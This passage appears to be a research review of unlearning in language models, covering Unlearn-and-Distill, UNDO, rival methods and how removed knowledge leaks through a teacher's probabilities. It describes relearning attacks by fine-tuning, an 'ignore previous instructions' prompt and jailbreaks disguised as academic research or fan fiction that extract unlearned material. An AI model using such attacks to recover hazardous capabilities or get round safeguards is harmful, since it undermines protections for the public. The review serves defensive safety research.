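How soon a curve approaches the reference model's original level (3.47 for Korean and 86.75 per cent for multiplication and division) and how far the student's curve is from the oracle's are more useful than the height at which a curve starts. Starting heights can be misleading. A GradDiff model starts at 35 because unlearning pushed it far past the uniform level, and it has to lose that excess before it can predict any Korean.

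With all three methods and in both tasks, the unlearned teacher relearned quickly and its student relearned much more slowly. In some cases, the student's curve was close to the oracle's. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where unlearning had worked poorly on the teacher, but the student still resisted the attack better than the teacher did. The pattern was the same for the strongest attack and for the average over learning rates.

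The full paper's abstract describes distillation as transferring desired behaviours and leaving undesired capabilities behind. The version that Lee and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings describes it as transferring "behaviors" and leaving "latent capabilities" behind. The second wording is more accurate, because a student would learn a harmful behaviour just as readily as a desired one if its teacher showed it.

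### Why a hidden capability would stay behind

The proposed explanation is that only behaviour the teacher expresses produces a training signal. The mathematics of the loss makes this precise. For a softmax output, the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the student's score for token x is

q(x) − p(x),

where q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so a token gains when the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does.

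In the earlier example, the untrained student gave "sofa", "roof" and "piano" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With the original teacher, the push on the three scores is +0.30, −0.10 and −0.20, and the student learns that cats tend to sleep on sofas. After perfect unlearning by MaxEnt, the teacher gives each word a probability of one third, so the push becomes about −0.07, +0.03 and +0.03. The teacher's weights may still link cats to sofas, but these three numbers don't depend on that link.

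*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues, more speculatively, that a fresh student learns to cover the range of behaviour it sees, and that a hidden capability may lie outside that range. To reach it, the student would have to extrapolate without the structures the teacher developed in pre-training. The essay also cites research on subliminal learning, in which a teacher's traits passed to a student through seemingly unrelated data only when both had started from the same weights.

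If the explanation is right, two students with the same outputs should relearn at different speeds when only one of them started with the capability. The oracle-matching experiment tested this by changing only the starting weights while holding the teacher, the data and the final outputs almost constant. It is the best evidence for the explanation. Unlearn-and-Distill alone is weaker evidence because its teacher and student differ in more than one way.

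The explanation also implies that the choice of unlearning method should affect the student only through the teacher's outputs. The results fit this reasonably well. The three methods work in very different ways, yet distillation made each more robust, and the student was least robust where the teacher's outputs still showed part of the capability.

Two results are evidence against another possible explanation for the slow relearning, that training on near-uniform targets makes a network hard to retrain on Korean regardless of any Korean ability it retains. The unlearned teachers had also trained on such targets, and they regained Korean quickly. The student of the oracle had learned from a normal model's predictions, with no artificial noise, and it still relearned slowly.

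Another possibility is that distillation makes the student worse at learning anything new. The comparison with the oracle makes this less likely, since a generally damaged student should learn more slowly than the oracle, and the best students learned about as fast. Fine-tuning all the models on a third language, such as Finnish, would be a useful further control. The reference model had already learned two languages, which might in itself help it learn another. If it learned Finnish no faster than the oracle did, its advantage in Korean would have to come from knowledge of Korean.

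Unlearn-and-Distill is effectively data filtering when the forget set is easy to recognise. The unlearned teacher outputs noise on forget-set text, so the student learns nothing useful from it, much as if someone had deleted it. A classifier trained on the same few labelled examples could filter the corpus directly, perhaps with less compute. The two approaches differ when harmless text also leads the teacher to make predictions that reveal unwanted knowledge. Deleting the dangerous pages would leave those predictions in place, whereas good unlearning might change them.

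### From Korean to dangerous knowledge

Korean is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages use different scripts. A model needs only a few characters to select between its normal predictions and the altered ones. Arithmetic is somewhat harder to separate, because the same names, objects and numbers appear in both the forget set and the retain set, but the operation in a problem is still easy to identify. Dangerous biology, by contrast, shares its vocabulary, methods and many of its facts with ordinary biology.

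The proportions are also unrealistic, because half of the reference model's language data was Korean, while hazardous material makes up a small share of a normal corpus. It is unclear which way this biases the result. A smaller body of knowledge should be easier to keep out of the distilled network, but unlearning may also miss more of it if the developer has few examples.

The smallest Gemma 2 model has about twenty times as many parameters as the language models in these experiments, and it trained on a thousand times as many tokens. A larger teacher's soft labels contain finer distinctions, and a larger student can learn more from them. A larger student may also be able to work out what it was never taught. For example, a model that can add reliably and write out its reasoning could calculate 7 × 8 by adding eight sevens, without relearning multiplication. Specific facts, such as the properties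 of a particular pathogen, are harder to derive.

The experiments used one kind of attack, fine-tuning on the forget set. Researchers generally regard it as among the strongest, but other attacks would test the explanation in different ways. If a fresh student has no latent capability, fine-tuning on harmless text of the kind Hu and colleagues used should help it no more than it helps the oracle. One could also adapt Deeb and Roger's test by retraining each model on half of the 400 multiplications and testing it on the other half. If the student outperformed the oracle on the second half, that would suggest that some knowledge had survived distillation.

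Even a perfect result would provide limited security, because a student that relearns as slowly as an oracle can still learn. Anyone with enough Korean text could teach it Korean, and the same holds for biology if the necessary material is public. Robust unlearning removes the shortcut of recovering knowledge the developer already trained into the model, so an attacker needs good data, computing power and the skill to use them. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the data are to find.

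Lee and colleagues ran one larger test, on the 2B Gemma 2 model and the WMDP questions. They used UNDO, a variant that takes less compute and starts the student as a damaged copy of the teacher, so the test does not show how a fresh student of that size would behave.

Others have done related work but have not repeated the experiment. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (December 2025) combined unlearning and distillation in a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text. After unlearning, the model answered 29.3 per cent of questions about the forgotten images correctly. Relearning on 20 per cent of the forgotten data raised this only to 30.6 per cent, though larger shares restored more. This is encouraging, but it only compares the model with itself before and after relearning. It does not show whether the model relearns as slowly as one that never had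 the knowledge, and it is not evidence about students that start from random weights.

As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication of Unlearn-and-Distill at this scale or a larger one. The direct evidence for fresh students comes from eight combinations of teacher and task, all tested by one team on models with no more than about 300 million parameters.

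## Paying for partial robustness with UNDO

Unlearn-and-Distill discards all of the original model's weights, including those unrelated to the unwanted capability, and trains new ones from scratch. That is a lot of compute to use when the developer already has a finished model. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), a variant that needs less compute because it damages the weights instead of replacing them. More damage makes the capability slower to return under attack, but the model then needs more training to recover its other abilities.

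### Damaging a model and repairing it

UNDO has three steps:

1. Apply a standard unlearning method to the model. The result serves as the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the weights of the copy, which becomes the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence as the loss, until its ordinary abilities return.

The second step replaces each weight θ with

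(1 − α)·θ + α·β·N,

where N is a random number of the kind engineers use to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight disappears. The noise scale β sets how much randomness takes its place. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher. At α = 1 and β = 1 it starts from random weights, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

Take a weight of 0.050 and a random draw of −0.040. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the values in the team's main comparisons, the new weight is

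0.4 · 0.050 + 0.6 · 0.1 · (−0.040) = 0.0200 − 0.0024 = 0.0176.

Most of this change is shrinkage. The noise amounts to only about 5 per cent of the original weight, and the sign stays the same.

The two-weight model from the previous section suggests why shrinkage might help. The suppressed version had a = 0 and b = 1, and an attacker needed 6 steps to bring its output to half the target. Shrinking both weights with α = 0.6 leaves a at 0 and reduces b to 0.4, and the same attack then takes 17 steps, compared with about 55 for a fresh model. The repair does not restore b, because the output already equals the teacher's output of 0. In a real network, the repair rebuilds whatever the teacher's visible behaviour requires, and if the unwanted capability uses some of the same structure, part of it may return too.

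Lee and colleagues stop the repair when the student reaches 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data, whichever comes first. This rule compares the student with the unlearned teacher, which may already be worse than the original model. In the arithmetic task, the MaxEnt teacher solved only 79.5 per cent of addition and subtraction problems, so the repair can stop when the student solves about 75.5 per cent.

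### How robustness rises with damage

To place UNDO between its two extremes, Lee and colleagues attack three models and compare their performance P on the forget task afterwards:

robustness = (P of UNDO − P of unlearning alone) / (P of data filtering − P of unlearning alone).

The data-filtering model is the oracle. In an example with invented numbers, the model with unlearning alone solves 80 per cent of multiplication problems after the attack, the oracle 50 per cent and the UNDO model 62 per cent. Robustness is then (62 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.6. A score of 0 means the damage and repair gained nothing over unlearning alone, and a score of 1 means the model resisted the attack as well as the oracle. The team measures compute as the number of training steps in the repair divided by the number needed to train the oracle.

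They tested eleven values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 on the language and arithmetic models, with MaxEnt teachers, β fixed at 0.1 and five random seeds. In both tasks, robustness and the length of the repair increased with α. In the language task, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even α = 0.2 noticeably slowed the return of Korean. In arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. At α = 0.6, the repair needed around 35 per cent of the pretraining corpus for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic.

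The noise scale mattered much less. In a separate set of language runs, the team varied β from 0.05 to 1.0. Standard noise helped at α = 0.1, but at most other settings the smaller values did as well as β = 1.0 or better. Damage across the whole network seems to be what matters, whether it comes from noise or shrinkage.

Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and labelling only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The compute figure is less favourable than it looks because it counts training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher, which adds about a third to the computation when the two models are the same size. If the steps cover equal amounts of text, UNDO needs about 80 to 107 per cent of the arithmetic that retraining does. At full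 robustness, it therefore saves mainly on labelling.

### Rival methods on the small tasks

Other researchers had already tried to make unlearning robust without such a long repair. Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with three of their methods:

- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds, at each training step, the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, and trains against that worst case. The aim is a model whose outputs barely change when an attacker moves its weights a little.
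- Representation noising (RepNoise) combines unlearning with noise in the model's activations on the forget set.
- UNDIAL trains a model to match its own scores after an adjustment that lowers those of the tokens to be forgotten. It is a form of distillation, but it does not damage the weights first.

The team tried eight settings each for SAM and RepNoise and twelve learning rates for UNDIAL, and measured every model before the relearning attack, after 40 steps of it and after 500. Plain GradDiff and MaxEnt looked good before the attack but deteriorated rapidly under it. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect against the stronger attacks. UNDO, with α = 0.6, was the most robust at every attack strength and set a new Pareto frontier, meaning no other method had both better retained performance and better resistance.

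UNDO also had far more training than the methods it was compared with, but the oracle-matching experiment suggests that this alone does not explain its lead. In that experiment, the copy of the reference model also had a long training run, in a setup close to UNDO with α = 0, and still relearned quickly, so the damage seems to be necessary.

Xiao and colleagues later tested SAM on other models and found a similar weakness. SAM sometimes slightly reduced recovery after relearning, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with worse general performance.

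### The WMDP test on Gemma 2

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on a more realistic task, using the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP and the smallest Gemma 2 model, Gemma-2-2B.

The forget and retain texts in the standard WMDP collections differ in many superficial ways, and the team suspected that unlearning methods were using these differences to reach a low loss without forgetting much of what the benchmark tests. The team therefore had a Gemini Flash model turn the texts into question-and-answer pairs, which left fewer differences besides the subject matter. It then applied RMU or MaxEnt for 90 steps. For each combination of method and field, it chose the teacher that had kept the best general performance from three candidates.

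The team set α = 0.25 and β = 0 for the damage step, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. It then repaired the students on 300 million tokens. About 70 per cent of this text came from educational web pages and Wikipedia, and most of the rest was synthetic chat data from other models. Google had trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, so the repair used 0.015 per cent as much text.

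Lee and colleagues describe seven relearning attacks, although their list has eight entries. The attacks differ in training data, passage length and learning rate. Some also shrink the attacked model's weights by 5 per cent and add a little noise before fine-tuning, which is a milder version of what UNDO does to weights. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these attacks than to the others, which shows that a defence can resist some attacks and still fail against different ones. The team ran every attack configuration on UNDO but only the most promising ones on all the methods, so any bias in the search worked against UNDO.

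Over four seeds, UNDO slowed relearning in both fields and with both unlearning methods, but it also lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent. With this loss taken into account, UNDO no longer had a clear lead. It was on the Pareto frontier for biology and competitive for cybersecurity, but SAM, RepNoise and the plain unlearning methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general performance. UNDIAL was not part of this test.

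Lee and colleagues blame the short repair. Their results at higher values of α support this explanation:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the value that worked well in the small tasks, the repaired model did no better on MMLU's four-option questions than guessing. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the small models did at that setting, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used. They expect AI companies to have the compute and the original training data for this. No one has shown that the small-model results would carry over even with those resources.

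The test lacks two comparisons. It had no oracle version of Gemma, because making one would have meant retraining the model on filtered data. Without an oracle, we can't place UNDO on the scale from 0 to 1. The repaired models were also weaker in general, and a model may score lower on WMDP after an attack just because it is weaker. As with the small models, fine-tuning on an unrelated subject would help to check this.

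### Is the price too high?

Fabien Roger, who designed the T and V test with Deeb, found the UNDO results underwhelming. He had hoped for a method that would make a model almost perfectly robust with 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. On his reading of the curves, reaching only 50 per cent robustness takes about 30 per cent of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. He also doubted that anyone would want partial robustness for an intermediate amount of compute. A developer willing to use half the compute of retraining could use somewhat more and do a full distillation, which is more robust and avoids the risk of damaging an expensive model and failing to repair it.

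Members of the UNDO team replied that the robustness measure understates the method's benefit because the attack is so strong that even the arithmetic oracle learns a lot from it. This is partly convincing. The formula already allows for the oracle's own learning, so a strong attack does not automatically lower the score. But the score depends on how long the attack runs. A model that resists for 100 steps and then recovers the capability would score near 1 against a short attack and near 0 against a long one. Roger accepted that the measure understated UNDO's benefit and expected even a 1 per cent repair to help against jailbreaks, but he pointed out that the team had not tested this.

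The team also argued that the percentages are a better guide to the relative effects of different amounts of damage than to the compute a company would need. In their experiments, training a fresh student by distillation took about as much compute as ordinary pre-training, although soft labels ought to make learning faster. This may be because they left the temperature at 1, or because they pretrained their original models only briefly, which makes any later training look large by comparison. A company with a better recipe might need less compute, and could damage and repair a smaller model instead of a full-sized copy. The added compute is also lower for a developer who was going to distil anyway.

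Their other reply was that UNDO offers new options between suppression, which takes little compute, and complete retraining. Roger eventually accepted one use for these. A run with 10 per cent of the full compute could test whether the chosen unlearning method is likely to work before the developer commits to a full distillation. On present evidence, this is a better argument for UNDO than its use on a model for release, because a run that small gives only modest robustness. A test run only has to predict which teacher will produce the better student, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

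### Distilling back into undamaged weights

Some recent methods use distillation for unlearning with a tiny fraction of the compute UNDO needs. They train the original model to imitate an altered version of itself, without damaging the original first.

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) creates a teacher by giving the model an instruction, for example to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the instruction. For each training question, the method finds the 1,000 tokens the teacher scores highest at the start of its answer and trains the student to give them similar scores. The Harry Potter run used 100 questions about the books and a small set of unrelated ones, totalling 2,233 tokens.

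The results look impressive on ordinary tests. On 500 Harry Potter questions, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers fell from 39.99 to 5.98, while MMLU barely changed. UNDIAL reduced the overlap only to 29.09. On WMDP, DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7 to 29.4 per cent in biology and from 43.7 to 26.6 per cent in cybersecurity. However, the cybersecurity teacher was instructed to refuse every question about computer security. The student may therefore score low because it has learned to refuse, even if it still has the knowledge.

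Zhong and colleagues tested whether users could get around the training. A prompt telling the model to ignore previous instructions raised the overlap from 4.52 to 37.62 when the model had only the teacher's instruction, but only from 5.98 to 7.27 after DUET. Jailbreaks were more effective. Questions disguised as academic research or fan fiction extracted the target information in 35.62 per cent of attempts, and succeeded slightly more often against the three other unlearning methods in that test. These attacks change the prompt but not the weights, so they do not show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the answers.

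Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, take their signal from two small auxiliary models. One has trained on the forget set, in some experiments together with the retain set, and the other only on the retain set. The difference between them indicates what the forget set contributed. The method adds this difference to the large model's scores:

adjusted scores = large model's scores + s · (retain model's scores − forget model's scores),

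where s sets the strength of the adjustment. After softmax, this is the same as multiplying each of the large model's probabilities by (retain probability / forget probability)ˢ and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that s = 1:

| Next token | Large model | Forget model | Retain model | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| roof | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
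| piano | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The forget model assigns "sofa" a higher probability than the retain model does, so the adjustment lowers the large model's probability for "sofa". To avoid running three models for every user, Merchant and Levy train the large model to match the adjusted probabilities on the forget set.

On TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, the distilled model did better than models produced by earlier methods that change the weights. When the experimenters sampled many answers to the same question, it leaked no more than a model retrained without the forget data. Merchant and Levy also report that the training signal reaches the whole network and is strongest in the middle layers, and they conclude that the method does more than patch the final layers. This doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone, because RMU also alters inner layers, and fine-tuning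 restores what it hides.

Repeated sampling and jailbreaking search a fixed model for answers it might still give, whereas a relearning attack changes the model. Divergence Decoding closely resembles the oracle matching that Lee and colleagues tested, so their experiment gives a reason to expect that a relearning attack would recover the removed capability quickly. The adjusted scores approximate a model that never saw the forget set, and the student is the original model, with everything it learned still in its weights.

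Either method could also be used with UNDO, by supplying the teacher for a damaged or fresh student. A teacher that suppresses more of the unwanted capability while keeping more general ability should give a better result. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the instructed teacher in their own setting with a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged, the student forgot less of the target material and lost more general knowledge.

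### More selective methods

UNDO damages every weight, though most have little to do with the unwanted capability. Roger suspected that targeting the noise at the relevant weights could reduce the compute needed to the 1 per cent he had hoped for, and the UNDO team agreed that this was a promising direction. The team had already tried adding the noise over several rounds, but in those limited trials, adding it all at once led to faster repair for the same gain in robustness.

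*LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) comes closest to Roger's idea. It uses a ratio of gradients to estimate which weights matter most for the forget set, adds noise to them and then fine-tunes them. Noise consistently improved forgetting, even when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. In one comparison, adding noise reduced the word overlap with forgotten answers from 0.084 to 0.072. This gain is small, and the measure covers only what the model outputs before an attack. The oracle-matching result is a reason not to infer robustness from such measures.

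Other researchers make the unlearning itself more selective, without a damage step. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) notes that a single part of a network often helps to encode many things, so switching it off would harm all of them. CIR instead finds the patterns of activation that are common to many texts, which are probably irrelevant to the fact being unlearned, and removes them from the calculation of the weight update so that the update concentrates on what is specific to that fact.

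When Xiao and colleagues tested CIR under relearning, it reduced recovery and preserved general performance better than the basic methods did, but an attacker could still restore some of the knowledge. Adding their own low-variance technique reduced recovery substantially further and gave the 31.6 per cent in cybersecurity mentioned earlier, with almost no loss on MMLU. The two teams used different models and attacks, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but this appears to be a better trade-off than UNDO's result on Gemma, with much less compute.

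*Erase or Hide?* (2025) traces weak unlearning to neurons that suppress knowledge instead of erasing it, and proposes a method intended to prevent them from forming. It reports better resistance to retraining on TOFU and one other benchmark. The paper also tests the internal layers of the unlearned models on a task where guessing would score 50 per cent. After a standard gradient-based method, accuracy in some layers was about 20 per cent. The information must still be there, because reversing each answer would give about 80 per cent accuracy. With the new method, accuracy was close to 50 per cent.

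No published study seems to have tested UNDO and these newer methods against the same attacks on the same model. Which works better may depend on what the developer wants to remove. Members of the UNDO team expect targeted noise to work best for narrow capabilities stored in a small part of the network, as some individual facts appear to be. A broad ability such as deception probably draws on many parts that the model also needs for harmless purposes, so a selective method has little to target. Damaging the whole network avoids the need to locate the capability, but the repair may rebuild the shared parts too.

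## When removed knowledge leaks through the teacher's probabilities

A fresh student keeps none of the old weights, but it trains on its teacher's probabilities, which can reveal knowledge that never appears in the text. If those probabilities contain traces of a capability, the student can still learn it. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes damage to the old weights as necessary for robust unlearning but not sufficient.

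### A secret in a harmless sentence

Researchers who developed Unlearn-and-Distill explain the problem with the example of a company that has two data centres, a well-known one in Leeds and a secret one in Turin. The teacher learned about both. The developer wants a student that knows only about Leeds, and so deletes every passage about Turin from the distillation text. One of the remaining sentences is "The company's data centre is in Leeds".

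When the teacher predicts the place name, it has processed only "The company's data centre is in", and it has learned two good continuations, one of which is Turin. It gives probability to both. The student trains on those probabilities, so it learns about Turin even though the sentence doesn't mention it.

Here are some invented probabilities for the original teacher and for a version that the developer has unlearned badly:

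| Next token | Original teacher | Badly unlearned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Turin | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Each of 100 other cities | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The badly unlearned teacher would pass most tests, because its most likely answer is Leeds and it gives Turin only about once in fifty answers. But Turin is still twenty times as likely as any city except Leeds, so anyone who can read the list of probabilities will see it ranked second.

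How much of this reaches the student depends on the labels:

| What the student trains on | Original teacher | Badly unlearned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full soft label | Turin at 0.30 | Turin at 0.02 |
| Two most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one | Turin at 0.33 | Turin at 0.022 |
| Most likely token only | No Turin | No Turin |
| Ten completions sampled from the teacher | 97% chance that Turin appears | 18% chance that Turin appears |

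Keeping only the K most likely tokens (top-K labels) removes the secret only if at least K other tokens rank above it. Gemma 3's method of sampling 256 tokens per position would include Turin more than 99 per cent of the time, even with the badly unlearned teacher. Sampled text leaks the secret more slowly and is easier to filter. A text filter can easily find and delete a completion that mentions Turin, but it would miss a soft label in which Turin appears only as a probability attached to a sentence about Leeds.

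Thorough unlearning would lower the probability of Turin to 0.001 in every context, so no form of label would reveal it. The team therefore argues for changing the teacher's predictions instead of the distillation text.

### Two failures in the original experiments

Unlearn-and-Distill had its weakest result with a teacher that still showed some of the unwanted capability. After RMU, Lee and colleagues' arithmetic teacher solved 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems and only 62 per cent of addition and subtraction problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent, respectively.

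Other learning rates would not have solved RMU's problem. The gentlest setting left 23 per cent accuracy on the forget set. A harsher one reduced this to 2.5 per cent but also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction to 44 per cent. When the two methods had about the same accuracy on the forget set, 13 to 14 per cent, a MaxEnt teacher kept 86 per cent accuracy on the retain set and an RMU teacher kept 68 per cent.

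Lee and colleagues conclude that the student's robustness can depend on how well the teacher balances forgetting and retention. Leakage would explain this, but the RMU teacher was worse at both, so the comparison cannot show whether forgetting or retention mattered. Accuracy also understates what a teacher reveals. A teacher that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.3 fails the problem, but its soft label still gives the student information about the right answer. A better test would record the probability each teacher gives to correct answers and check whether that probability predicts how fast the student relearns.

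That relation may not be simple. In the language task, the RMU teacher typically gave the correct Korean token a probability of about 1 in 1,400, compared with 1 in 240,000 for the MaxEnt teacher. Yet Lee and colleagues single out only the arithmetic result as weak. The RMU teacher's probabilities may have carried little more information than which Korean tokens are common, and a student would learn that within a few steps of training on an attacker's own data.

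The team reported a clearer failure in a preliminary experiment, but gave no figures. The experiment used TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that language models wrote in simple vocabulary. The team trained a small teacher model to unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning attacks. According to the team, a student trained only on filtered data would not have been.

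Knowledge of trees is much harder to isolate than knowledge of Korean, because "tree" is a plausible next word in many stories, such as when a child climbs something in the park, a kitten gets stuck in something, or a bird builds its nest. A teacher that has only stopped writing about trees may still give the word some probability at many of these points, even when the next word turns out to be "slide" or "box".

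### Memorised facts that the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, measured this kind of leak in much simpler networks. They trained a teacher until it had memorised a set of examples, gave a student the teacher's soft labels for some of them, and tested the student on the rest. In most of the experiments, the inputs and their classes were random, so nobody could work out the class of one example from the others. A student that beat chance on the withheld examples must therefore have got the information from the teacher's labels.

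In the smallest experiment, the examples were points on a plane, randomly assigned to three classes. Students trained on hard labels for 60 per cent of the points classified about 30 per cent of the remaining points correctly, roughly the same as guessing. Students trained on soft labels classified about 50 per cent correctly. With 20 classes, the scores were about 6 per cent for hard labels and 66 per cent for soft labels.

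A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The student gets the scores for two inputs:

- (1, 1) has a score of 5;
- (1, −1) has a score of 1.

Only w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2 fit both probabilities. With these weights, the student can compute a score of 1 for the withheld input (−1, 2), so the answer is "yes". The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1 would also fit the hard labels for the same two inputs, which are both "yes", but they give the withheld input a score of −1 and the answer "no".

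A linear teacher with d weights needs d such scores to give itself away. If it memorised n examples and the student gets scores for a fraction ρ of them, the student can recover the teacher exactly once

ρ · n ≥ d.

The teacher can memorise up to about 2d random examples. This leaves a range of set sizes where it has memorised every example and its labels for only part of the set reveal the whole set. With d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, the formula gives n = 2,000. In the experiment, students passed 99 per cent accuracy on the withheld examples at about n = 2,020. With somewhat fewer examples, they recovered only part of the information, and above roughly 3,100 the teacher could no longer memorise the set.

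Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. When the teacher had memorised a fairly small set, the student memorised the teacher's soft labels and did better than chance on the withheld examples. With a larger set, the student could no longer fit all the labels it was given, and its accuracy on the withheld examples was sometimes lower than with the small set. With enough labels, the student switched to a different solution that matched the teacher on every input. In runs with 100,000 examples, of which the student saw 65 per cent, accuracy jumped to 100 per cent on both the seen and the withheld examples partway through training.

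In the experiment closest to the language-model setting, Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 random classes. Students trained on soft labels for 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the sequences correctly classified 21, 52 and 65 per cent of the others, respectively, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. These students started from the same pretrained weights as their teacher rather than fresh ones. Those weights could not have contained associations that the experimenters invented later, but research on subliminal learning suggests that shared weights may make a teacher's knowledge easier to pick up.

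### Temperature and small probabilities

Temperature had a large effect on the leak. To study it, Behrens and Zdeborová used addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. They stopped training one teacher when it had memorised these sums but not yet learned the rule.

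At a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of this teacher's sums got all the withheld ones right. On sums that the teacher had never seen, they did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, soft labels are almost the same as hard labels, and it no longer mattered which teacher a student had. Given enough examples, these students worked out the rule for themselves and outperformed the teacher. Hard labels had closed the leak, but they did not prevent the students from learning addition in another way. (A very high temperature also destroys the information, because it makes every label nearly uniform.)

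Another experiment resembles the choice between filtering the text and unlearning the teacher. It used 100 random classes, and students saw 70 per cent of the teacher's data. When Behrens and Zdeborová removed every training example of one class, the student still did well on withheld examples of that class, because the soft labels of the remaining examples included a probability for it. When they instead kept the examples but set that class's probability to zero in the labels of all other classes' examples, accuracy on the class fell sharply and the other classes were almost unaffected.

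Very small probabilities mattered too. Setting just the smallest of the 100 values in each label to zero made students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher perform much worse. Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that top-K labels may therefore fail to carry memorised facts. That would help a developer worried about leaks, but it depends on the information being spread thinly over unlikely answers, as it is with random data. In the data-centre example, Turin was the second most likely token, so a top-K label would remove it only at K = 1.

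### Learning from unfamiliar images

In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*, Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in image classifiers and called it unseen knowledge transfer. They divided photographs from 20 broad categories into five domains, each with a different kind of object from every category. For example, one domain might represent sea animals with dolphins and another with whales.

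Michel and colleagues trained one teacher on domains 0 and 1. A student that learned from this teacher's soft labels for images in domain 0 scored 37.8 per cent on domain 1. When they added images from domain 4, which the teacher had not been trained on, to make up half of the distillation data, the score on domain 1 rose to 77.2 per cent. The student had still seen no images from domain 1.

The student's scores rose by 39 points on domain 1, but by only 4 and 12 points on domains 2 and 3, which the teacher had not trained on. More varied images could help a student on any domain, regardless of what its teacher learned, so the smaller gains on domains 2 and 3 suggest that most of the gain on domain 1 came from the teacher's knowledge.

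Michel and colleagues explain this by saying that a confident teacher passes on only specific knowledge about the image, whereas an uncertain one also reveals more general knowledge. To have this effect, the added images had to be related to what the teacher knew. In a longer test with three teachers in succession, the average score was 61.9 per cent without added images, 71.4 per cent with domain 4, 67.0 per cent with photographs of birds and 59.8 per cent with handwritten digits. This suggests that removing dangerous passages from a corpus is not enough if related passages remain, since those are most likely to draw out the teacher's knowledge.

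The transferred knowledge was fragile. After the student learned from a second teacher, which did not know domain 1, its score on that domain fell from 77.2 to 43.3 per cent. This shows only a fall in visible performance, because Michel and colleagues did not test how quickly the student could relearn the domain. They warn that unseen knowledge transfer could give a student undesired knowledge by accident, and that someone could exploit this deliberately.

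Some evidence suggests that distillation loses detail. *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compared the internal features of 20 distilled image classifiers, 20 ordinary ones and 20 teachers. The ordinary models relied on many features that occurred in only a few images. The students had fewer of these, and used about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for the ordinary models. If rare facts in a language model depend on similarly rare features, distillation might drop some of them. But the teachers used about 59 features per image, so the students may have copied this pattern from them. A teacher that relied more on memorised detail might pass more of it on.

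### Would filtering the distillation text do as well?

Roger questioned whether unlearning the teacher adds anything beyond what filtering does. As he understands RMU, the unlearned model is in effect a hidden classifier that produces noise on harmful text and behaves normally otherwise. He suggested using an ordinary classifier instead. The developer would skip the tokens it flagged, or use noise as their targets, and the student would learn from the original teacher on all other tokens.

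The team answered with the data-centre example, in which the leak occurs in text that no filter would flag. In their view, unlearning before distillation corresponds to filtering before pre-training, because both change what the student learns to predict. They also had some preliminary evidence from the TinyStories setting. When they removed stories about trees from the distillation text but left the teacher unchanged, the student still performed well on such stories. They got the same result with Korean.

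Roger accepted that an original teacher can leak in this way but doubted that RMU would stop it. He argued that if an RMU model behaves almost exactly like the original on text it does not treat as harmful, it will leak whatever the original leaks there, and he was about 60 per cent sure of this. The team guessed that small differences on harmless text matter a great deal, but they had not tested this.

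The data-centre sentence shows why the answer may depend on the unlearning method. The harmless sentence and the secret one are identical up to the place name. A model that only switches between normal predictions and noise must therefore produce noise for both or predict both normally. GradDiff lowers the probability of "Turin" there and raises that of "Leeds", so it could in principle treat the two sentences differently.

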